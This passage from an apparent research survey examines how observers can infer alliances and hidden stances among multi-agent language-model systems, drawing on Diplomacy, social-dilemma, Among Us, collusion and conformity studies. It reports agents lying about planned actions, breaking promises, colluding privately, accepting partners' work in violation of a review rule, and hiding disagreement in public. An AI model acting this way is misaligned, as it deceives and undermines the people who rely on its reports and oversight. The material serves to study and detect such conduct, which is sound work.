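The experiments tested four models with each of the three kinds of relation. In 10 of the 12 comparisons with three agents, groups with only friendly ties clearly outscored groups with only hostile ties, by 37 to 82 points. The other two comparisons, both with Qwen-3-32B, were inconclusive. But specifying friendly ties in the prompt often added little compared with specifying no relations. In five-agent groups, for example, GPT-4.1 scored about the same either way.

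Telling three-agent groups that their relations were neutral also changed the results. These groups scored lower than groups with no stated relations in 11 of 12 comparisons. The difference between a neutral tie and a missing one therefore affects how agents behave, as well as how an observer records their relations.

In the other task, three different models debated a question. Each answered independently, then revised its answer twice after reading the others' responses. Friendly ties had an especially large effect for a team of openly available models answering difficult multiple-choice questions. The relation here was influence, and the figures below cover questions on which the three initially disagreed.

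| Outcome of initial disagreements | All ties hostile | All ties friendly |
|---|---|---|
| All three agents ended up agreeing | 33.8% | 76.9% |
| Share of those agreements that were correct | 66.9% | 58.4% |
| Agreed on a wrong answer | 11.2% | 32.0% |
| Agreed on the right answer (calculated from the first two rows) | 22.6% | 44.9% |

Friendly ties made the agents agree more often on both right and wrong answers, but agreement on wrong answers grew faster. Shen and colleagues reworded or reordered the instructions in a test on 100 of the questions, and agreement still rose.

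This team's majority answer was more accurate with friendly ties than with hostile ones, for all three kinds of relation and on both sets of factual questions. But across both teams, accuracy was lower with friendly ties than with no stated relations in 10 of 12 comparisons.

In debates with friendly ties, the agents gave way to one another and usually ended up on the same side. An observer could easily mistake them for a coalition, although they gained nothing by agreeing on a wrong answer. In the influence condition, a positive score was an instruction to follow one another's lead, so some of their agreement came from obeying it. But on questions of opinion, friendly attitudes and trust also produced more agreement than hostile ones, so obedience doesn't explain all of it.

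An operator can also create a real coalition with a sentence in a prompt, if it leads two agents to make sacrifices for each other. An observer can't infer this from agreement alone, but could look for such sacrifices or compare the agents with copies that had no such instruction.

The fishing task could have tested this. In one of its prompts, John and Kate are friends and both hostile to Jack, the balanced triad that balance theory associates with an alliance of two against one. But the published scores describe the whole group, so they don't show whether John and Kate left more fish for each other than for Jack. The researchers tried every arrangement of friendly and hostile ties but compared groups by how many ties were friendly, not by whether the triads were balanced.

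### How much weight to give balance

An observer can use balance as a prior, an expectation held before reading the messages between two agents. Suppose A is friendly with C, C is hostile to B, and the messages between A and B look friendly to a reader that is right 80% of the time. The reading favours a plus by 4 to 1, but balance predicts a minus, so the sign the observer infers depends on how strong the prior is.

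If the agents behaved like the players in Pardus, where such ties were hostile about 11 times as often as they were friendly, the combined odds would be 11 to 4 in favour of a minus. The observer should then overrule the reader, and would have a 73% chance of being right. If balance favoured a minus by only 2 to 1, the combined odds would be 2 to 1 in favour of a plus, and the observer should keep the reading.

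No published experiment gives this ratio for AI agents. Cisneros-Velarde reports the final states of triads, but the individual updates would be more useful. Each update records what an agent did after learning the signs of the other two ties, so counting them would show how often an agent turned against a friend's enemy. Cases where one of those ties is friendly and the other hostile would be especially informative, because the product rule predicts that the third tie will be negative, while a general tendency to be friendly would make it positive.

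Until someone measures the ratio, an observer can reasonably use balance to choose which messages to reread, but it is a poor reason to change a tie's sign. Replacing "appraisal" with "opinion" can move one model from 100% to 18.75%, so an observer who hasn't seen the agents' instructions can't know how strongly to expect balance. With models like the Llama pair, it may be safer to assume at first that most ties are friendly.

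These experiments also provide little evidence about how well signs can be read from messages. In the original triads and the fishing and debate tasks, the prompt supplied the signs. The agents in the replication talked to one another, but the researchers judged balance from opinions that each agent wrote in answer to a question the others never saw. Those opinions are closer to the agents' stances than to their expressed signs. Comparing them with the conversations would show how well a reader can infer the opinions from the messages.

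The experiments also don't test whether incentives produce balance among AI agents, as they do among the players in Hiller's game. The agents in the triads could change their relations but gained nothing by doing so. The agents that shared a fish stock had something to gain, but their instructions fixed their relations. A Diplomacy player has a reason to choose its allies carefully and is also free to drop them.

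## Games and tasks in which agents' words can be checked against their actions

Researchers can use games to check whether a sign read from messages is right, because each recorded move supplies a behavioural sign to compare with it. In some games, they also assign hidden teams, so they know the true sides before anyone speaks.

### Ratings, tone and promises in Diplomacy

In the Diplomacy software that Duffy and colleagues built, each model rates every other power from −2 (enemy) to +2 (ally) and revises the ratings after negotiating. For every pair of powers on every turn, researchers can therefore compare their messages, their private ratings of each other, and the orders that followed.

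The simplest way to read a message is by its tone. The researchers ran an emotion classifier over the messages of four models, with 20 games per model, and compared each model's aggression with its average relationship to the other powers. For three of the models, aggression rose as relations worsened, with correlations between −0.75 and −0.93. (The paper prints the smaller figure without a minus sign but describes the relationship as strongly negative.) The fourth, Mistral-Small, kept about the same tone and relations throughout.

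These correlations average over all of a model's partners, which limits their use to an observer. As models gain units, they become more aggressive and their relations worsen, so the two averages would be correlated even if a model were rudest to the powers it liked best. To find alliances, an observer needs to know, for example, whether France is harsher to Italy than to England in the same turn.

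The ratings also depend partly on the messages, because a model sees the round's messages when it revises its ratings. In a separate experiment, every other power began by rating Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey had one phase of negotiation to win them over. Some powers raised their ratings of Turkey, and lies and apologies worked better than reasoned argument.

Two models often rate each other differently. Even Kimi-K2, Grok 4 and DeepSeek, whose ratings matched best, gave and received the same rating only 60–70% of the time. GPT-4o gave the lower of the two ratings in more than 40% of its relationships. As a model comes to dominate the board, it tends to rate everyone as an enemy while the others stay closer to neutral.

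In one game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and OpenAI's o3 played Russia. In autumn 1903, Russia demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, and Turkey agreed although it could have defended itself. Russia took the city and then moved on Ankara. Turkey's messages stayed friendly throughout the attack. It kept asking for cooperation, and when it lost in 1905, it accepted defeat graciously and told Russia about Italy's plans. As France, the same model had invaded a weaker Italy that had met all its demands, so a model's manner towards one opponent does not reliably predict how it will treat another.

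Promises allow a more direct comparison between words and moves. The researchers used two instances of GPT-4o as judges, in eight games per model:

1. One judge read the messages that the tested model sent as France and sorted its promises into four types. If a message might contain several promises, the researchers kept the one the judge was most confident about.
2. The other judge read France's next orders and decided whether France had kept its promise.

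Average rates of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. All four models date from 2025. The rates varied even more between types of promise:

| Promise | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of a conflict | 10.4% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 29.9% |
| Protect, or not attack | 18.9% | 34.1% | 28.7% | 49.3% |
| Join an attack | 59.8% | 62.3% | 78.1% | 61.6% |
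| Support a unit or position | 65.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 71.8% |

A promise judged broken isn't necessarily a sign of hostile intent. The judge counts a failure to act as a break, and some failures are mistakes, since the game engine rejected 6–14% of the models' orders. The judge also counts offers of the form "If you..., then I..." as promises. A player who makes such an offer breaks no promise if the other player doesn't do its part, but the judge's instructions don't mention checking this. The judgments are also uncertain, since three versions of the judge agreed 84% of the time on 50 test messages, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance (0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

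The type of promise helps to separate hostility from failure. Kimi-K2 and Gemini-2.5-Flash broke promises to join an attack at nearly the same rate, but Kimi-K2 broke promises to stay out of a conflict almost three times as often as Gemini-2.5-Flash. A power can break a promise to attack by doing nothing, whereas it usually has to act to break a promise to stay out. An observer should therefore treat an attack after a promise of peace as much stronger evidence of a negative tie than a failure to give promised support.

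### Plans, announcements and actions

A broken promise in Diplomacy doesn't show whether the agent lied or changed its mind. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used agents' private plans to distinguish the two. Five agents played one of six standard games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the whole group and then secretly chose what to do. The researchers counted a broken announcement as premeditated if the announcement had differed from the agent's plan.

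The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five were copies of one model. The figure in brackets is the share of those breaks that were premeditated.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma: order a cheap or expensive dish and split the bill | 96.7% (>99%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (>99%) |
| El Farol Bar: going out pays only if fewer than half go | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
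| Tragedy of the Commons: catch up to five fish, but too large a total ruins everyone | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma: someone must give up a small gain or all lose | 29.2% (4%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
| Public Goods: give up to five tokens to a shared pool | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
| Weakest Link: the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15.3% (76%) | 0% | 25.0% (75%) |

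Overall, about 79% of the broken announcements were premeditated, but the share was below half in four of the 17 groups that broke any. GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma nearly always announced what it planned to do and then did something else. The prompt may also have encouraged deception, because it asked each agent in advance both what it would do and what it would say.

Llama-4-Maverick broke between 10.1% and 98.6% of its announcements, depending on the game, which is the widest range of any single model. A model's honesty in one game is therefore a poor guide to its honesty in another. The paper gives a range of 0% to 98.6% "for the same model", but the 0% is Claude Opus 4.6's rate in Weakest Link and the 98.6% is Llama's in El Farol Bar.

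A broken announcement can also benefit the other agents. In the Diner's Dilemma, each diner gains by ordering the expensive dish, because the others pay most of the extra cost, but everyone does better if all order the cheap one. GPT-5.2's agents usually announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and earned 2.00 each per round. Llama's agents did the reverse and earned 2.99. Reading every broken announcement as hostile would mark the ties in both groups as negative, although Llama's agents were saving one another money.

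Trust ratings can be equally misleading. When one Claude agent dined with four GPT-5.2 agents, all of them ordered the expensive dish in every round. At first they usually announced the cheap one, but by Round 3 they announced their real choice. Their average trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, although none of them had become more generous. The agents had learned to trust one another's announcements, which is different from expecting help.

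Differences between models can also look like coalitions. A single Llama agent that announced first among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The researchers attribute this gap, which could be mistaken for the result of an alliance, to Llama adjusting its choice to the others' announcements while the Claude agents treated announcements as empty talk. But in a group with three GPT-5.2 agents, two Llama agents earned 2.85 more per round than the majority.

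These agents chose their own announcements, so the results reflect both what they announced and whether they kept to it. To study only whether agents keep to an announcement, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned the announcements in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*. Nine models each read what they had supposedly announced and what the other players had announced, then chose an action in a single-round game. On average, they broke the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. This measures promise-breaking, but it can't show how agents word their promises or how informative freely chosen messages are.

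The researchers also sorted the breaks by who would gain or lose from them if everyone else kept their word. Each rate below covers only the scenarios in which that kind of break was possible.

| Effect of the break | How often models made it |
|---|---|
| Helps the agent without harming the group | 72.9% |
| Helps the agent at the group's expense | 38.4% |
| Helps the group without helping the agent | 27.7% |
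| Helps neither | 19.3% |

An agent that announced it would stay at home might go to the bar because there was still room, and this would harm nobody. When they broke an announcement, most models usually didn't acknowledge it in their explanations. That is weak evidence that they failed to notice, because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning.

In both experiments, the announcements went to the whole group, so breaking one doesn't show whether the tie between any particular pair is positive or negative, even when the agent's motive is clear.

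### Hidden teams in Among Us

Social deduction games do have hidden sides. For *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us, in which one or more impostors try to kill crew members without being caught. Copies of Llama 3.2, now an old model, played every role in groups of four to eight. When a player reports a body or calls a meeting, the survivors talk and then vote on whom to eject.

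Impostors and crew members spoke almost alike. A language model classified about 35,000 utterances by function. Directives, such as a suggestion to check a room, made up 99.3% of the crew's utterances and 98.1% of the impostors'. Factual claims, including alibis and denials, made up 0.5% of the crew's and 1.7% of the impostors'.

That difference is statistically clear with so many utterances, but it would rarely be enough to identify an impostor. If a player speaks ten times and each utterance is independent, an impostor has about a 16% chance of making at least one factual claim, and a crew member about 5%. The labels are also noisy, as three runs of the labelling model gave the same label to only 41% of utterances.

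Looking for lies would not help much either, because only 2.2% of the deceptive utterances were outright falsehoods, while 91.2% were vague or noncommittal. Deception was more frequent in games with more ejections but had no reliable link to winning.

The study did not test whether a reader could identify the teams. Votes would be a natural behavioural sign for such a test, because voting to eject a player is a hostile act. But triads might not help much, because crew members don't know who is on their side and may accuse one another by mistake. Minus signs between them would then reflect missing information instead of rivalry, and the method could split a crew with a shared aim into several camps.

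### Agreements to collude that agents don't carry out

Messages can also suggest an alliance that has little effect on behaviour. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied teams of agents that were supposed to cooperate on scheduling hospital patients, allocating software tickets or arranging meetings. In some runs, two agents could also write to each other privately, and in some of those the researchers told the pair to maximise their own joint reward. A language model scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5, and the researchers scored the actions separately, using regret.

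An agent's regret is the reward it could have earned by changing only its own choice, minus the reward it did earn. Suppose four agents choose software tickets, and A and B are the suspected colluders:

| Agent | Reward earned | Best reward available | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 7 | 2 |

A and B have an average regret of 0.5, and C and D have an average of 3. The coalition advantage is the difference, 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. A positive value means the suspected pair came closer than the others to the best they could do.

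This measure can miss harm because it holds everyone else's choices fixed. If A and B take the two best tickets, C may pick the best of what remains and have zero regret. The measure can also miss a coalition that isn't trying to benefit itself. When the researchers told a coalition that included the agent in charge of supplies to sabotage the hospital, even if its own members did worse, it damaged the whole team's result, including its own members'.

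The main experiment covered 19 models. For each, the researchers compared runs with a private channel to runs without one.

| Change from runs without a private channel | No instruction to collude | Told to maximise the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Collusion score for messages rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

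The advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, which is weak evidence that models collude without being told to. If private messages had no effect, random variation would still raise the advantage in about half the models. It would raise it in 11 or more about a third of the time, and in 15 or more only about 1% of the time.

Words and actions also failed to match across models. Models whose messages became more collusive did not gain a larger advantage. The correlations were slightly negative in both conditions (−0.24 and −0.14), but with only 19 models, neither could be distinguished from zero. Nakamura and colleagues use the term "collusion on paper" for agents whose messages contain plans to collude but who often choose ordinary actions.

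Agents may fail to carry out such a plan because they coordinate badly or lack the power. In the hospital task, coalitions that tried to gain covertly had low regret (0.02–0.08) if they included the agent that controlled supplies, compared with 0.2–0.32 for coalitions of ordinary departments. An observer could miss a coalition that tried and failed by relying on results alone, or overestimate its effect by relying on messages.

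The researchers knew which agents to compare. An observer who didn't could calculate the advantage for every possible pair, but the pair with the lowest regret would always seem to have done well, even if nobody had colluded. Triads may not help narrow the search, because if all the members of a team are polite to one another, a secret partnership between two of them creates no contradiction.

### Whether collusion belongs to a pair or an agent

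A tie connects two particular agents, so if A helps B because they are allies, A has no reason to help a stranger who takes B's place. Cahyono (2026) tested this in *Sticky Collusion* by replacing one member of a colluding pair.

Pairs of agents checked each other's work over several episodes. A rule allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log, but the logs never fitted into the messages, so an agent that followed the rule had to reject everything. The reward favoured acceptance, and many pairs began to accept short summaries instead. Once the agents in a pair had accepted each other's work in two episodes, Cahyono saved the history and continued it under different conditions. In one condition, he wiped one agent's memory, which in effect replaced that agent with a new partner in the same role and with the same name.

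With the reward stopped, the agent that kept its memory still accepted much of the newcomer's work without a complete log:

| Model | Acceptance with the old partner | Acceptance with a new partner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 88% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 56% |

The newcomers never accepted anything in return, so the behaviour continued without a cooperating partner. This suggests a habit of the agent more than a tie between two agents.

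But neither agent learned of the swap, so the remaining agent may have thought it was still dealing with its old partner. Cahyono checked this with GPT-6-Luna by announcing the replacement. Acceptance stayed at 73%, and none of the agent's 146 stated reasons mentioned the new partner. The newcomer's behavior therefore explains the fall from 88% better than its identity does. Cahyono did not run this check on the other two models, so Gemini's larger fall is harder to interpret.

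If the reward continued, collusion often returned. Within five episodes, GPT-6-Luna pairs with one experienced colluder were colluding again in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always colluded again, even when both agents were new. With newcomers from a different model, collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs.

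An agent that accepts everyone's work has no special tie to anyone, so an observer who saw A accept B's work could easily mistake the pair for allies. Checking how A treats other partners would help avoid this error. A null model that preserves each agent's share of friendly ties similarly accounts for how friendly each agent is overall.

Messages would have revealed few of these pairs. All 45 saved pairs had colluded, but only nine had made an explicit agreement by the time both agents first accepted a summary. GPT-6-Luna's pairs never made one. Some pairs may not have been coalitions in the sense used here. Cahyono describes accepting a summary as a reasonable response to a rule that nobody could follow, and two agents can both respond that way without trying to help each other.

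### When messages support cooperation

Other results suggest that messages can make agents' relations easier to infer. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of agents play four two-action games for ten rounds. In half of the 19,200 pairings, both agents sent a one-sentence message before each round. The messages were free and non-binding.

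Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages also increased the rate of mutual cooperation by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game, and raised both agents' earnings.

An observer cannot assign a stable positive or negative sign to an agent's behaviour if the agent helps and harms its partner in alternate rounds. Without messages, 91.5% of the agents running on Qwen 2.5 7B switched at every opportunity, so averaging their moves would show neither friendship nor hostility. Messages cut Qwen's switching by 83 percentage points.

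The effect was much smaller for some models. Lorè and colleagues tested four small models, and most of the average reduction in switching came from Qwen and Granite, which alternated almost mechanically without messages. Switching fell by only 14.5 points for Gemma and 8.3 for Falcon. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and scenario, messages made behaviour significantly more stable in 71 and less stable in five, all of which described the game as a social or team interaction. The comparison shows only that exchanging messages changes behaviour, so a reader might still be unable to tell from a message what its sender will do next.

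In Public Goods, GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in the opening round and 5% in the last, so its announcements became a good guide to its actions. However, it was mostly announcing that it would give little, and its earnings fell almost to the level of a group that gives nothing. In Diplomacy, Gemini-2.5-Flash kept about 90% of its promises to stay out of conflicts.

Friendly relations may also restrain a player. In Diplomacy without messages, o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, but with messages its lead was only 0.65 points and could have been due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from powers it was on good terms with. Alternatively, Kimi-K2 may have gained more from being able to negotiate.

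### The missing test

None of these experiments infers coalitions from triads and then scores the result, and no other published study of language-model games appears to do so. Kulkarni and colleagues' method for human Diplomacy comes close, but it considers each pair of players separately. The language-model version of Diplomacy already records most of the data such a test would need.

The observer would receive the messages from a set of seven-player games, but not the diaries, ratings or orders. One version of the test would include private messages, and another would include only messages sent to everyone. Seven different models should play the seven powers, so that the observer doesn't mistake similar players for allies.

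To create true labels, the researchers would secretly tell two powers in half the games to aim for a shared victory. The other games would have no assigned alliance, to show how often the method finds one that isn't there. The researchers would also need to check that the assigned allies helped each other, since they might not act on the instruction.

Every other pair would get a label based on its orders over the next few turns. The label would be a plus if the orders included more support than attacks and a minus if they included more attacks than support. Pairs with no contact would get no label. The label should depend only on what the two powers do to each other, so that balance isn't built into the answers.

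As a text-only baseline, a language model would read the messages between two powers and estimate the probability that they are friendly. The triad method would start from the same estimates and adjust them using the other pairs. Separate training games would show how strongly to adjust them. Those games would also provide the missing ratio for AI agents, which corresponds to the 11 to 1 ratio found in Pardus.

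Two stronger baselines are also necessary. One would add each power's general friendliness and whether the two powers share a border, because the models broke more promises to their neighbours. The other would give the language model all the messages at once. It might then infer that France's ally is fighting Russia, in which case a separate triad rule would add nothing.

**A measure of what triads add.** Three scores would cover the jobs that triads are supposed to do:

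- For correcting signs, count the wrong signs that the triads fix in each game and subtract the right ones that they spoil.
- For filling gaps, hide all the messages between one pair, predict its sign from the other pairs, and compare the accuracy with that of the baselines that don't use triads.
- For finding coalitions, count how often the method identifies the assigned allies, and how often it reports an alliance in games without one. Picking a pair at random would find the allies once in 21 tries.

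Suppose the text-only reader gets 17 of the 21 signs right, and using the triads then corrects two errors and introduces one, so accuracy rises from 81% to 86%. A control would take the other pairs' signs from an unrelated game. If accuracy rose just as much in the control, the improvement could not have come from balance among these particular players.

The 21 signs in a game affect one another, so the number of games matters more than the number of pairs. If using triads corrected half a sign per game on average, with a standard deviation of two signs between games, researchers would need about 125 games for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level. In 2025, twenty games with o3 as one of the seven players cost about $250. At that price, 125 games with seven equally expensive players would cost roughly $11,000.

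## What agents answer in private and what their internal states show

When agents play a game, an observer can compare their messages with their moves. When agents only talk, as many do, researchers can instead ask an agent for an answer that the other agents will never see, or examine the model's internal state, the numbers it computes while producing its next word.

### Public and confidential answers

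Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues used private answers to find out whether agents hide disagreement when they could lose something by voicing it. Two copies of one model spent five rounds discussing whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. Each agent's role gave it reasons to prefer one side, but the researchers never told it to agree, persuade or win.

The researchers varied what the agents knew about their relationship. Some debates had no background. In others, a past event or an expected future one gave each agent a further reason to keep to its own side. In the rest, the event made it useful for the first agent to agree openly with the second, or risky to disagree. For example, the two might be about to apply for a major grant that the publication would help them win. The researchers ran 750 debates, repeating each combination of ten models, three decisions and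 five kinds of background five times.

At each turn, the agent filled in a survey and wrote a reply, first in confidence and then again in public. Each reply began with the agent's decision. The table shows how often the first agent's public and confidential decisions differed. Each figure is based on about 75 turns.

| Model | No added background | Past reason to agree | Future reason to agree |
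|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.4% | 13.3% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 12.0% | 30.7% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 5.3% | 25.3% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0.0% | 37.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| GLM-5 | 5.4% | 82.7% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4 | 0.0% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 92.0% | 90.7% |

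Averaged over all models, the two decisions differed in 39.9% of turns when the first agent had a reason to agree, compared with 2.8% when it had no added background. When the background supported each agent's own side, they differed in only 0.5% of turns, so extra text in the prompt doesn't explain the increase. The second agent, which was under no pressure, gave different decisions in 0.6% of turns. An observer who knows which agent needs the other's goodwill can therefore give less weight to that agent's agreement.

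The paper reports a standard error of 1.3 points for the 39.9% average, the value expected from 1,500 independent turns. But the turns are not independent, because all five turns of a debate concern the same decision and the study used only three decisions. The rise is much too large to be due to chance, though the average could be quite different in other situations.

Comparing the wording of the two replies would have missed many of these cases. The researchers removed the stated decisions, then used a program to judge whether the two replies in each pair contradicted each other. It found contradictions in 19.4% of pairs, so in at least half of the cases where the decisions differed, the remaining text didn't openly conflict.

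Some agents explained why their private answers differed from their public ones. In one promotion debate, an agent wrote privately that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", although it still thought the evidence for promotion was too weak.

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues don't treat the confidential reply as what the agent really believes. Models are trained on many stories in which people speak frankly off the record, so the word "confidential" may simply prompt the agent to write that way.

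A low rate of difference between the two replies doesn't prove candour either. The rate would be low whether Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed openly or accommodated its partner in both replies.

The study also measured positions on an issue rather than ties between agents. The agent that doubted the promotion wasn't hostile to its sponsor, and it went along with the committee partly because that relationship mattered. An observer who marked their tie as positive because they agreed in public would have been right, and changing it to negative after reading the confidential reply would have introduced an error. To measure ties, researchers would have to ask each agent how it regards the other, both in public and in confidence. The private ratings in the Diplomacy software supply the confidential half of that comparison.

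### Giving in to a majority

Two studies from October 2026 seem to disagree about whether public agreement is stronger or weaker than it looks.

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, studied agents that give in to a unanimous group. They used facts that take two steps to work out:

1. The agent answers a question alone, such as what the capital is of the country that contains the Sagrada Família. To reach "Madrid", it has to work out "Spain", a word that nobody in the conversation writes.
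2. Three scripted agents all give the same wrong answer, such as "Rome".
3. The agent answers again. As it begins, the researchers convert its internal state into a ranking of the model's whole vocabulary, which has between 128,000 and 262,000 entries. They check whether "Spain" is in the top 100.
4. They subtract how often an unrelated country reaches the top 100. A score of 0 means that "Spain" appears no more often than the unrelated country.

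The researchers later repeated the test with the agent's own first answer hidden from it. The scores below cover only agents that gave in.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Score | Gave in, first answer hidden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

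An agent that says "Rome" can therefore still have a trace of "Spain" in its internal state. A transcript would show all four agents agreeing, even though one of them still has the premise of a different answer.

The trace may not show that the agent disagreed with the others. Ni and Zou say only that the model represents the premise, not that it believes it. In their second test, the trace survived when the agent couldn't see its first answer, and even when it had never given one, so the model can produce the trace just by processing the question. It may have worked out "Spain" and then copied the others without any real dissent.

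An intervention gives somewhat stronger evidence for two of the models. The researchers took agents that had given in, pushed their internal state towards "Spain", and checked whether the original answer became the most likely one. It did in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they pushed towards an unrelated country. In these models, the premise can still lead back to the old answer. However, the researchers chose the push strength that worked best after seeing the results, and the intervention had almost no effect in Gemma and none in Llama.

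A low score also doesn't show that the group persuaded the agent, even if an observer finds no trace of the original premise. In one check, a coordinator ordered agents to state a particular answer whatever they believed. Their own answers presumably hadn't changed, but the score fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less for the other three models.

### Taking over a claim without saying so

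Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, found the opposite pattern in open chats. Ten copies of a model discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. In the main comparison, three of them were told to keep asserting the same false answer, and nobody warned the other seven. After each round, the researchers asked each of the seven the question in a separate call that the others never saw. A different model labelled every public message as endorsing, rejecting, hedging on or ignoring the false claim. The study covered six models and 143 questions.

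With three attackers, 60.5% of the ordinary agents gave the false answer in private by the end, compared with 44.8% with one attacker and 0.6% with none. Over all rounds with three attackers, agents gave the false answer privately after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. When an agent's private answer was false, its public message usually hedged on the claim or ignored it (58% of the time).

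In a chat about where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born, an agent named Grace privately gave the attackers' answer, Orchies, both before and after one round. In the chat, it said only that it was puzzled by the discrepancy between Orchies and the correct answer, Amsterdam, so a reader would probably have counted it as undecided.

The private question told agents to use their own knowledge and the discussion, so they might just have been summarising the chat. To check, the researchers went back to the saved conversations and asked the agents for their own view, and the final share of false answers fell only from 58.8% to 53.1%. Hiding which earlier messages were the agent's own made no further difference, so the agents weren't simply trying to be consistent with what they had said.

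The public endorsement rate of 19.7% is less certain. Huang and colleagues note that indirect endorsements are easy to miss, so the true rate may be higher.

### Why the two results differ

In Ni and Zou's experiment, agents state an answer based on a premise that conflicts with one they still represent internally, so the transcript may make agreement look stronger than it is. Transcripts can also understate agreement. In the chats that Huang and colleagues studied, most agents that had adopted the attackers' answer didn't say so.

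Ni and Zou's agent had to complete a statement, so it couldn't hedge or change the subject, and everyone else was against it. The agents in the open chats could say whatever they liked, and the attackers were a minority. Huang and colleagues point to a similar pattern in people, where majorities mainly change what others say and persistent minorities mainly change what they privately think. This may explain the results here, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to test it.

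The researchers also measured different things. In this report, a private answer counts as a stance because the agent reports it when the others can't see, while a trace in the internal state doesn't because nobody asked the agent anything. An agent could answer "Rome" in private while still carrying a trace of "Spain", so both results could hold for the same agent.

Private answers don't reveal coalitions either. With three attackers, about four of the seven ordinary agents ended up giving the false answer, so an observer who could read every private answer would see a bloc of about seven. The converts had no shared aim. They had read the same claims many times, and some had probably picked up the false answer from one another, since an agent's chance of switching in a given round rose from 9% when no other ordinary agent had switched to 66% when at least five had.

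Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, measured hidden disagreement and real changes of answer in the same discussions. In every round, each agent stated an answer to the group and also answered in an isolated query. The researchers looked at agents whose previous private answer differed from the majority's. The withholding rate, c, is the share of these agents that now stated the majority's answer. Some of them had changed their private answer too, and the share that did so is the internalisation rate, a. This leaves:

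Share whose public and private answers differ = c × (1 − a)

If c is 60% and a is 50%, then 30% of these agents publicly agree with the majority while privately disagreeing. Another 30% have changed both their public and private answers, so the observer is right to count them as agreeing. The term "withholding" is a little misleading because it includes agents that the discussion persuaded.

Both rates depend on the set-up. Across nine models, telling agents to value cohesion raised the withholding rate, and telling them to answer honestly lowered it. Switching off a model's step-by-step reasoning had no consistent effect on withholding but reduced internalisation. By the formula, more agents would then agree in public but not in private. Like Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues, Mansuri and colleagues treat the private answer as a measurement and make no claim about what a model believes.

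### Finding groups in hidden states

An agent that wants to mislead can also lie in a private answer. Berg and colleagues avoid the agents' answers altogether and look for groups in their hidden states, the internal numbers of each agent's network. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the agents many times and record each one's hidden state.
2. For each pair, estimate the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one agent's hidden state reduces uncertainty about the other's. It is I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the two states are unrelated, it is zero.
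3. Draw a network in which each pair's tie has a weight equal to its mutual information.
4. Divide the agents in two by cutting through as little weight as possible, while avoiding divisions that just split off one weakly connected agent.

To do the last step, the method looks for a low value of the normalised cut:

Normalised cut = cut / vol(A) + cut / vol(B)

Here "cut" is the total weight of the ties between groups A and B, and a group's "vol" is the sum of its members' tie weights, so a tie between two members counts twice. Suppose agents 1 and 2 share a tie of weight 0.4, as do agents 3 and 4, and the other four ties each have weight 0.1. Each agent's ties then add up to 0.6.

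| Division | Weight cut | Normalised cut |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 0.4 | 0.4/1.2 + 0.4/1.2 = 0.67 |
| {1} and {2, 3, 4} | 0.6 | 0.6/0.6 + 0.6/1.8 = 1.33 |
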